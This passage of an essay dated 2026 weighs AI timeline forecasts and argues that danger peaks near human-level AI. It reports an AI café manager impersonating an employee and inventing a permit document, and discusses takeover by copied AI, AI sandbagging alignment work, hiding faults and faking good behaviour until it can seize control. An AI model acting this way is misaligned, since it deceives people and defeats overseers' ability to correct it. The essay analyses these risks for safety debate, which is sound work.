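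None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. If Claude does a quarter of the research at the same speed as people did, Anthropic saves labour but its models don't improve any faster. The share can also rise because Claude does extra work that nobody would have bothered with before. METR's estimate does measure the speed of improvement directly, but METR has to infer what caused it.

Anthropic's series is also a poor basis for predicting dates. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% in about November 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 90% in about February 2027. Both fit the two figures equally well, and the last tenth of the work may be much harder to hand over than the rest.

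### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately make development much slower. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

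They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They first estimated that progress is about 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as without it. Roughly, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for about 80% of that, or 0.72, which gives about 1.7. The result depends heavily on both inputs. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same share gives 1.24. If it is 1.9 times as fast but AI accounts for only half of the increase, the result is 1.45.

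A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026.

When a measurement is this surprising, the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts with the model's 4% chance that the result is true, and thinks METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a result if it was true and a 10% chance if it was false. After reading the report, she should raise her estimate to 25%. If she had less faith in the model and started at 20%, she should raise it to 67%. Lifland and colleagues mostly accept METR's result and are looking for the mistake in their model. They call that search highly preliminary and have not reached strong conclusions.

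The new forecast uses several methods, most of them simple extrapolations, which extend a recent trend without calculating how further automation would change it. One of them extends the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good research directions and experiments.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
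| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of runaway progress | Some time in 2027, if better software alone can sustain it |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

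The last method gives the earliest date. The full model contains many uncertain quantities, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves, so Lifland and colleagues ran it many times with different values and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median run, AI's research taste had already matched a median human researcher's by September. Unlike the simple extrapolations, the model then accounts for how better AI speeds up work on its successors.

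A weakness of this filtering is that it assumes the model describes AI research correctly and only its numbers were wrong. In the model, a speed-up of 1.7 usually means that AI is already a capable researcher, so the surviving runs soon reach a superhuman one. If Anthropic's scores rose partly for a reason the model doesn't include, such as catching up, those runs start with AI that is better at research than real AI is.

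The date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required AI to have been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. Many of the remaining runs had risen to 1.7 faster than a start of 1.2 in May would imply, so the requirement favoured runs with slower growth. The February date therefore depends on how quickly AI became useful as well as how useful it is now.

The simple extrapolations make fewer assumptions about feedback, and most of them still give a date of 2027. But they are not independent. Several use only data from Anthropic, and one date comes entirely from staff reports, which METR considers very weak evidence, while another comes partly from them. If those reports grow more exaggerated with each new model, the dates that depend on them will be too early. All the simple extrapolations will be too late if automation speeds up progress further.

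None of these methods can show that AI will acquire good research taste on schedule. METR's evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, while choosing a research direction often requires a judgement that nobody can check for months. A superhuman AI researcher would have to make such judgements as well as the company's best people, so for one to arrive in 2027, AI would have to improve rapidly at the skill for which the evidence is weakest.

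### Will the acceleration continue?

METR looked at algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

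Anthropic's statements largely agree with METR's. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised to publish a report with the company's own analysis within weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its safety policy's threshold for faster progress, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has observed.

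At the end of November, Dario Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future". He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will review its progress in January and may extend the delay, according to AFP (cited in Dima, 2026, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI*).

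Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify either measure, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training and what its staff use each model for. Even if the company keeps to both, a six-week delay would barely change a forecast whose methods give answers more than a year apart. The 14-day wait targets the feedback loop more directly, but it would slow the loop much only if new models began to arrive every few weeks.

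## Could human-level AI arrive within five years?

Some kinds of human-level AI could well arrive by the end of 2031. An automated coder will probably arrive by then, AI that can do all remote work might, and machines that can do every task, including physical ones, probably won't. Any of these can arrive by then only if AI keeps improving quickly, including at things it still does badly, and nothing halts development for long.

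### Why the chance may be highest before about 2030

In 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that if AI capable of contributing to AI research does not arrive by about 2030, it will be less likely to arrive in any given year after that. At the time, the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year.

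Todd expected a company to spend about $10 billion on a single training run by 2028. A run ten times larger would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the next tenfold increase would require trillions. Companies would also run out of qualified people after only a few more increases like OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Todd concluded that growth would slow between 2028 and 2032 unless AI could replace human researchers by then.

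Slower growth in effective compute would lower the chance each year of producing an AI that can do a researcher's work. Nobody knows how much effective compute that takes. If each tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough, a year of twelvefold growth is about three times as likely to produce such an AI as a year in which computing power and efficiency each grow by 50%. Todd put the chance of AI with transformative effects by around 2030 at roughly even, though he said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

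### Money, power and chips in 2026

Companies have so far found the money to keep increasing their AI spending. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) puts the combined AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $750 billion this year. They spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

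That is a rise of 83%, which can't continue until 2031. Five more years of growth at that rate would take annual spending to about $15 trillion, roughly half of America's current GDP. Google, Meta and Amazon already spend more cash than they take in, and Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about 55% more than in 2026. Growth in spending may therefore begin to slow next year.

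Customers could pay for further growth. In July 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimated that data centres costing $600 billion would have to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). Growth at most software companies levels off after a year or two of success, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still more than doubling their revenue each year after it had reached several billion dollars (*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, 2026).

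Chips may be a tighter limit than money. The world's AI computing power is tripling each year, but the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20%, according to Wiblin. The AI industry makes up the difference by using better chips and taking over factory capacity that used to make chips for phones and computers. In 2025 Todd estimated that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many.

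Suppose chips improve by 40% a year and factories make 20% more of them each year. For AI computing power to triple annually, AI's share of factory output must then grow about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the share would rise fivefold in less than three years, by about 2028. If it stopped rising there, computing power would grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

Shortages are already raising prices. By July 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more than it had in December. According to *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* (劉, 2026), a shortage of memory chips was also making data centres more expensive in April. Some of the extra spending therefore buys no extra computing power.

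Electricity could become a limit at about the same time. Todd expected AI chips to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many chips would use 40%. More efficient chips and data centres in other countries would reduce that figure, but developers would still need many new power plants.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how far slowing growth in computing power would delay AI. They assume that better algorithms come from running more experiments, which require computing power, and that adding researchers makes no difference. In their model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% success is longer, at seven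 years, because AI would have further to go when the slowdown began.

Those dates are now too late, because they were based on time horizons doubling every seven months, and horizons have since grown much faster. But the model can still give a rough estimate of the delay. If computing power grows 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, a four-month doubling time becomes about eight months. At the recent pace, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in July 2028, about when the slowdown would begin. With the slowdown, the 80% horizon would get there in early 2030 instead of spring 2029. A chip shortage alone would therefore not delay either beyond 2031.

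The delay could be shorter still if AI speeds up research, as METR thinks it already has at Anthropic. In the model, only computing power limits research, so it cannot represent this effect.

### Learning, memory and reliability

Demis Hassabis has often listed the abilities that AI still lacks. His move to chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, was announced in August 2026, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). In January of that year, he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Unlike people, who learn from each day's work, a model doesn't automatically update its underlying knowledge after training.

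Hassabis also lists better memory, long-term planning and, according to Kahn, learning from only a few examples. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* also quotes him calling current systems "jagged intelligences", which can do something remarkable and then fail at something elementary when a question is phrased slightly differently. In January he thought AGI would probably require one or two more breakthroughs.

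AI has already become much more useful without any apparent breakthrough in continual learning. In October 2025, many people in the industry thought AI agents would remain unreliable until someone solved that problem. Within two months, tens of thousands of programmers were giving large projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin knows of no progress on continual learning that could explain the change. He thinks the models made fewer mistakes at each step. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time.

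Making fewer mistakes may be enough for an AI to complete a week-long software project. It helps less in jobs where people rely on years of experience with the same customers and colleagues. Companies can give an AI written records or retrain it on what happened, but nobody has shown that this can replace that experience.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, makes a related argument in an interview with Wiblin (2026). He compares a new superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but could not yet run Apple. He thinks such a system might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Thousands of copies could pool what they learn, but they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. If some senior jobs required three years of experience, AI would have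 to start them by the end of 2028 to be able to do all remote work by the end of 2031.

### Work that is hard to check

AI improves fastest at work that a computer can grade, but a computer can't grade much of a manager's work. A manager may not know for months whether a decision was right, and sometimes never finds out. Wiblin considers this the best argument against human-level AI arriving early.

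Test results depend on how tidy the work is. OpenAI's GDPval consists of clearly specified tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models outperformed professionals on about 40% of the tasks. By July 2026 graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though by then the graders were AI systems. AA-Briefcase gives a model a month of office work, with thousands of disorganised files and colleagues who want different things. Fable 5 completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

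A company called Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the mistakes are better evidence of the AI's limitations than the loss is.

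AI is also improving at this kind of work. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models' earnings rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 over a year of AI progress. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. If AI's earnings kept growing tenfold a year, they would pass that level in less than a year, but results in a simulation are weak evidence of how well AI could run a real shop.

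Nobody has a measure that shows whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on tidy work. It also isn't clear how much training on tasks with checkable answers improves everything else. If it helps a lot, developers can mostly continue what they are doing, but if it helps only a little, they could have a superhuman programmer in 2029 that still can't manage a small business. Wiblin suspects the companies know more about this than they have published.

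### Language models and the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. At Davos in January 2026, he said they had succeeded because "language is easy". In his view, an AI must predict the consequences of its actions before it can plan, and it can't learn this from text alone. He pointed out that AI can pass the bar exam, yet there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere. His new company aims to build AI that learns how the world works from video.

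LeCun has underestimated language models before. In 2022 he said no text-trained model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but within about a year GPT-4 could explain this. He also said at Davos that he could not imagine building agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions. Language models now complete week-long software projects, so either they can predict the consequences of their actions on a computer, or they can do this work without that ability.

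LeCun's case is much stronger for physical work, where the lack of capable robots is real evidence. It also has less bearing on dates than people often assume, since LeCun himself said in 2025 that human-level AI might be only several years away, by a different route. Hassabis rejects the idea that language models are a dead end. He told Kantrowitz that large models will certainly be a key component of AGI, and that the only question is whether they will be the only one.

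Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, expects no AGI this decade. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) adopts a very demanding definition that Hassabis gave in January, which requires the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso and the physical skill of an elite athlete. Someone could accept his forecast and still expect AI to do most office jobs by 2031.

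### Will progress slow from 2027?

Ord expects the current way of improving AI to become too expensive. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models reason for longer, which adds a cost every time the model is used, whereas training is paid for once. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he estimated that companies could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it required as much computing power as the first stage of training, and then about tenfold again. He therefore predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

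Part of this argument has weakened. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Redwood Research found that as AI took on longer tasks, its cost stayed at about 3% of what a person would charge. Wiblin argued in January 2026 that AI was on its way to costing more than human labour, but largely withdrew the claim after seeing this result. At 3%, a company could spend about 30 times as much on AI for a task before a person became cheaper.

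Ord's prediction is about 2027 and later, so nobody can test it yet. He also warned that benchmarks could hide a slowdown if they ignore cost. But even a severe slowdown would not necessarily delay human-level AI past 2031. If the doubling time for time horizons rose from four months to eight in January 2027, the 50% horizon would still reach a working year around January 2030, and the 80% horizon would reach it in mid-2031. That would leave almost no time within the five years for AI to learn the parts of a job that METR's tasks leave out.

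### Pauses and interruptions

Governments or companies could also stop AI development on purpose. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for international tools to manage the speed of AI development. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided to lift it.

A short pause in training would delay human-level AI by less than the length of the pause. If companies keep buying chips while they are not allowed to train new models, they can train much larger ones as soon as the pause ends. When computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, computing power accounts for more than half of the growth in effective compute. A one-year pause might therefore cause a delay of less than six months. A moratorium lasting many years would have a far greater effect, but one that covered only superintelligence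 might still allow companies to build an automated coder.

War could also interrupt AI development. In February 2025 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. Todd thought an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of AI chips, perhaps for a couple of years. Research could continue for a while on chips that companies already owned.

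### The answer under three definitions

An automated coder, meaning AI that can replace a company's programmers, will probably exist by the end of 2031. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that by early 2026 AI could often complete very large software projects if success was easy to verify and the work required few new ideas.

The members of the AI Futures Project agree. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August even the latest of the group's three medians was January 2030. In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier, and all its forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which must also be an automated coder, in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a lot. Wiblin thinks full automation of AI research, which is harder,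 is plausible in 2028, though he also sees a real chance that it will take until the mid-2030s. The main doubt is whether AI can do the parts of an engineer's job that no test can grade, such as deciding what to build.

The evidence supports a probability of perhaps 20% to 50% that AI will be able to do all remote work within five years. It would need to handle messy work and long jobs, where current AI still makes elementary mistakes. But it would not need a body, and AI has five years to improve.

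Forecasters disagree most about when AI will meet this definition. Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 implies that it will probably do so within five years. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. They then gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so they would presumably give a higher chance by 2031. Scott Alexander's forecast for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs implies about a 40% chance by the end of 2031, if his probability rises evenly between the dates he gave. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. That is probably too low given the panel's recent record, though the panel also sets a stricter standard for AGI.

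**Machines that can do every task** are unlikely by the end of 2031. Somebody would have to know how to build a robot cheap and skilled enough for each physical job, though millions of robots would not need to exist yet. For that to happen in time, AI would probably have to take over its own development within about two years and then make very rapid progress in robotics.

The AI researchers' latest 50% date, 2042, fits this view. Metaculus users' date of November 2030 does not undermine it, because passing one robotics test is much easier than doing all physical work.

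### Could anyone justify a probability near 0% or 100%?

Anyone who puts the probability of AI that can do all remote work within five years near 0% must be confident that at least one obstacle will last that long. People were recently just as confident that agents could not become useful without continual learning. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, who wrote in March 2026 that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against transformative AI coming soon.

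Multiplying the probabilities of overcoming each obstacle to human-level AI gives too low an estimate if one advance could remove several obstacles. That might happen, because an AI that could learn from experience would probably also remember more, make fewer mistakes and manage longer projects. A sceptic who gives AI an even chance of overcoming each of five obstacles would get 3% by treating them as independent, but the probability would be 50% if AI would overcome either all five or none.

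Near-certainty that human-level AI will arrive within five years is no easier to justify. If developers had a 90% chance of overcoming each of five independent obstacles, they would have only a 59% chance of overcoming all of them. A forecast close to 100% also requires almost no chance that a war or a long moratorium will delay AI beyond five years.

Ord gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between three and 100 years from now, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that people should make wide forecasts because experts have disagreed for so long. However, some of those experts made their forecasts before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so their disagreement now deserves less weight. Ord's median date is 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as capable of taking over the world and of doubling the pace of science, but he says he can't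 rule out its arrival within nine months.

More extreme probabilities are easier to defend for the other two definitions. Someone who thinks robots will improve slowly could reasonably give machines that do every task a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. Even before the November update, Kokotajlo gave an automated coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, assuming no deliberate slowdown. But his two colleagues, who used the same model, gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years.

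## Why would the danger be greatest near the human level?

Much of the argument that danger peaks near the human level goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Human-level AI here means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, including AI research. Two later essays take the argument in opposite directions. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done without destroying humanity. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) argues that AI could do much of the work of making its successors safe.

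The argument has five premises:

1. Much weaker AI can't take control from people permanently, but human-level AI might, because it can run as many fast copies.
2. Progress speeds up near the human level, which leaves people little time to notice and correct mistakes.
3. AI at this level helps to build and align its successors, so it can pass its faults on to them.
4. Safety methods that worked on weaker AI must then work in conditions where nobody has tested them, and a failure may allow no second attempt.
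5. If people get through this period with AI they can trust, that AI helps to protect them from later dangers.

The first four are reasons to expect the danger to rise, and the last is a reason to expect it to fall again. Without the last, the danger might stay high.

### Could AI no cleverer than people take control?

Many ambitious people have tried to take over the world, and none has succeeded. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* considers whether each reason they failed would also stop an AI that plans about as well as a person but doesn't share human values.

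Some of the reasons people don't take over the world might not apply to an AI. Most people don't want to rule the world, and those who try find it exhausting and risk prison or death. An AI might not share that reluctance and might never get tired. But it would start with few resources, and it would have to compete for money and influence with people and with other AI systems of similar ability. It also couldn't survive for long after killing everyone unless it could keep the power on and replace broken hard drives.

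The ability to copy itself would give an AI advantages that no person has. People can get rid of an AI on one computer by deleting some files, but copies on many computers are much harder to remove. The AI could also test changes on a copy of itself, though it would need the skills of a machine-learning engineer to make real improvements. A commenter on the essay adds that identical copies might be loyal to one another, whereas a human ruler has to worry about soldiers who steal, desert or rebel.

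Another commenter thinks that bad luck eventually stops most would-be rulers. If one faced a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping them, the chance of getting past them all would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If a thousand AIs each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 4%, and with a million attempts it would be close to 100%. But copies of the same model would tend to fail at the same obstacles, and people would respond to the first failures, so a million copies would have far fewer than a million independent chances.

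*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* argues that a large group of copies of an AI might be able to kill everyone even if none became cleverer than a person. The essay points out that copies with identical values might coordinate extremely well and do the work of many laboratories at once. Running them might also take much less computing power than training a cleverer model.

A commenter objected that a group like this would amount to all of humanity working in perfect coordination, which is already superintelligence, and that the first human-level AI might instead think 50 times more slowly than a person. The point about speed now looks weak, because AI models usually finish METR's test tasks several times faster than people do. The point about coordination is stronger, because thousands of copies would share the same blind spots, and it isn't clear how well they could carry out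 a plan lasting months.

Fast thinking also has limits. MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, which gives them about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that they would not develop technology 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time. Human-level AI would face the same delays and be worse than a superintelligence at finding ways around them.

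Human-level AI could therefore be dangerous, but how dangerous depends on how many copies can run, what they have access to and how good people's defences are. An AI that can do all of a company's AI research may still be poor at other things a takeover requires, such as manipulating people. In that case, AI could speed up its own development for some time before it could take control. People could also use weaker AI to do great harm, but that is a different danger from AI taking control.

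### How much time would there be?

According to MIRI, AI passed through the human range in the board game Go in about a year, going from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. MIRI expects AI to pass through the human range quickly in science and engineering too, because computers have advantages that don't stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can add more chips far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain.

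Critics commenting on MIRI's essay replied that Go is unusual. One of the essay's defenders partly agreed and gave some longer histories. Go programs could play reasonably well by 2009 and took about eight years to far surpass every human player. The same progress took chess programs about 40 years, starting in the mid-1960s, and took programs that recognise dogs in photographs about five.

How long AI takes to surpass the best humans depends on the skill level from which the time is measured. All Go professionals are near the top of the human range, so the gap between the worst and the best of them is small. If AI researchers at leading companies are similarly close in ability, AI could go from matching an average one to surpassing the best within months, even if it had taken years to become useful.

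*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a general reason to expect a slower passage through the human level. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first. That version would already transform the economy and greatly increase military power. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate.

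People who expect a fast takeoff often compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have built an advanced civilisation, so perhaps a small improvement in AI could also make an enormous difference. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage, so weaker but still useful versions should come first.

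AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also finds no convincing argument for a large jump. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate a single advance delivers, and large jumps are very rare in any technology. But the transition can be short even without a jump. Christiano's slow takeoff lasts only a few years, and he warns that people could easily handle it badly if they don't prepare.

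The evidence from 2026 fits his view better than it fits a sudden jump. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic seems to have started before AI reached the human level, since AI there still seldom completes research by itself. But world output shows no comparable change. The clearest early warning may come from inside AI companies, so a government that watches only economic growth could miss it.

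Speed matters because it takes time to find and fix a fault. Suppose a company needs three months to notice that its model misbehaves, find the cause and retrain it. At the old pace of research, its newest models advance by three months' worth of progress in that time. If research moves ten times as fast, they advance by what used to take two and a half years, and the repair may not work on them. If AI also makes the repair ten times as fast, the models advance only as far as they used to in three months before it is ready. So the danger depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as the rest of AI research.

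### Would AI pass on its faults or help to fix them?

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI speeds up its own development. In the second, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next AI safe. It might find better ways to align AI, measure how dangerous a new model is, or help companies and governments agree to slow down. Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely if alignment is hard, AI greatly speeds up AI development but not the work of making AI safe, and nobody slows development.

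He calls the best period for this safety work the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety enormously but people's defences would stop it from taking over. He calls the next period the "spicy zone", when AI could take over and people have to rely on it not wanting to.

Better computer security and other defences could lengthen the period when AI is very helpful but can't yet take over, and AI could help to build them. But there may be no such period, because the abilities that would make AI very helpful might also let it take over. Or progress might be so fast that the period lasts only a few weeks.

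MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align superintelligence. An AI with the wrong goal has a reason to keep that goal, because a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve it. Such an AI might deliberately do poor alignment work while doing its other work well. Carlsmith quotes other critics who say people must solve alignment before they can safely rely on AI to help with it.

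Accidental faults could also spread. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious fault, such as a habit of reporting success when its work has failed, and passes that fault on. If nobody repairs such faults, the tenth generation has a 40% chance of having one. If developers have a 50% chance of repairing a fault each time they build a new generation, the figure settles at about 9%. An AI that hides its faults would make repairs less likely and raise the figure.

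OpenAI announced a plan like Carlsmith's in July 2023. Its new superalignment team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power to help align superintelligence. MIRI notes that OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after many resignations and complaints that the company had given it far too few resources. This supports Carlsmith's worry that companies will invest too little in this kind of safety work, but it isn't evidence that the plan can't work, because the plan was never properly tried.

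He also worries that AI will learn to speed up capabilities research long before it can help much with safety. This is plausible, because many capabilities experiments produce a score that a computer can check, while it is much harder to measure whether an AI has good motives. The safety loop also needs better tests. The ones that AI models designed for METR were of no use, though models may get better at designing them.

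Carlsmith still considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety and thinks giving up on it now would be extremely foolish. He says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

### Would there be a second chance?

Developers can safely test an alignment method only on AI that couldn't take control if the method failed. MIRI argues that such tests reveal little about AI that could take control, because many problems don't appear in weaker AI, and an AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it can take control. Bostrom had already made the second point in 2014. If the method fails on AI that could take control, people may not get another try.

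One defender of MIRI's essay compared this to building a satellite that runs different software in space from what its engineers test on the ground. Another compared it to raising dragons in a city. Even if the dragons take ten years to grow, their owners still have to apply what they learned from small dragons to dragons that can burn down the city.

Critics replied that test conditions always differ somewhat from real ones, but the results often carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. They argued that anyone who thinks this particular change will make safety methods fail should explain why.

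The critics also distinguished between the point at which AI starts to plot against people and the point at which it could succeed. If it starts much earlier, while it is still fairly weak, researchers can catch it and test ways to stop it. If it starts much later, people will first have very capable AI that isn't plotting against them and can help them prepare. The danger is greatest if the two points are close together, because researchers then have little time to learn from failures, but there is no strong evidence that the points are close.

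One of MIRI's defenders gave an example in which 24 things change when AI becomes able to take over. Researchers have already seen early signs of 12 and correctly guess another six, but they don't foresee the last six. As a result, a third of their safety methods fail, and everyone dies.

Another commenter objected that the other two-thirds might be enough. If six methods each have an independent two-thirds chance of working, the chance that all six work is only about 9%. But if any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, the chance of success is 99.9%. The methods probably wouldn't fail independently, though. If all six depended on the same assumption, they would be no better than one, and a clever AI would look for a shared weakness like that.

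Critics also complained that the essay largely ignores the years that might pass between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. During those years, AI's growing power would be much more obvious to everyone. Researchers could study real examples of AI with bad goals, use AI for alignment research, and give it sensitive tasks they would not trust to a superintelligence. One commenter thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

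MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without aggressive government action. One critic put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, which is still a large risk. If the critics are right, the years near human-level AI are very dangerous but also offer the best chance to reduce the danger.

### Would the danger fall afterwards?

Trustworthy AI could reduce many later dangers. Carlsmith suggests that it could secure the world's computers, detect rogue AI, and help produce tests and vaccines for new diseases. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that total risk would probably stop growing after superintelligence arrived, because either the superintelligence would prevent all further catastrophes, perhaps including asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, or a catastrophe would already have happened.

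This is a version of an older idea. Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan, Toby Ord and others have claimed that humanity is living through a unique "time of perils", in which it will either make civilisation secure or destroy it (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025, *Existential Risk and Growth*).

One trustworthy AI may not be enough to end the danger. If a careful company builds one, a careless rival could still build a dangerous AI a year later. MIRI similarly points out that if some companies stop voluntarily, others can continue. The danger would fall only if people used trustworthy AI to defend everyone against dangerous AI, or if governments stopped anyone from building it.

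### How concentrated would the danger be?

The hazard rate, h, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The total risk over a period is:

total risk = 1 − exp(−∫h dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. When this sum is small, it nearly equals the total risk. The exponential keeps the total risk below 100% however large the sum becomes.

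For example, suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for five years, then 10% a year for a year and a half while AI passes through the human level. The first five years add 0.005 to the summed hazard and the next year and a half adds 0.15, so the short window contains 97% of the 0.155 total. The total risk is 1 − exp(−0.155), or about 14%. Removing all the danger from the first five years would barely change this risk, but halving the hazard in the window would cut it to about 8%.

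These numbers are invented, so they can't show that the danger is concentrated. If the hazard in the first five years were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the window would contain 75% of the sum. The result depends even more on the hazard assumed for the years after the window.

| Hazard for 50 years after the window | Share of summed hazard in the window | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 14% |
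| 0.1% a year | 73% | 19% |
| 1% a year | 23% | 48% |

In the last row, the yearly danger is ten times higher during the window than afterwards, but most of the total danger still comes later. The claim that most of the danger falls near the human level therefore depends heavily on the assumption that trustworthy AI would make the world much safer afterwards.

The danger can also look less concentrated to someone who doesn't know when the window will open. If it were equally likely to open at any time in the next 15 years, a forecaster today would estimate an average hazard of about 1% a year, spread over the whole period. The hazard would still jump to 10% a year once the window opened.

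### Would a longer window be safer?

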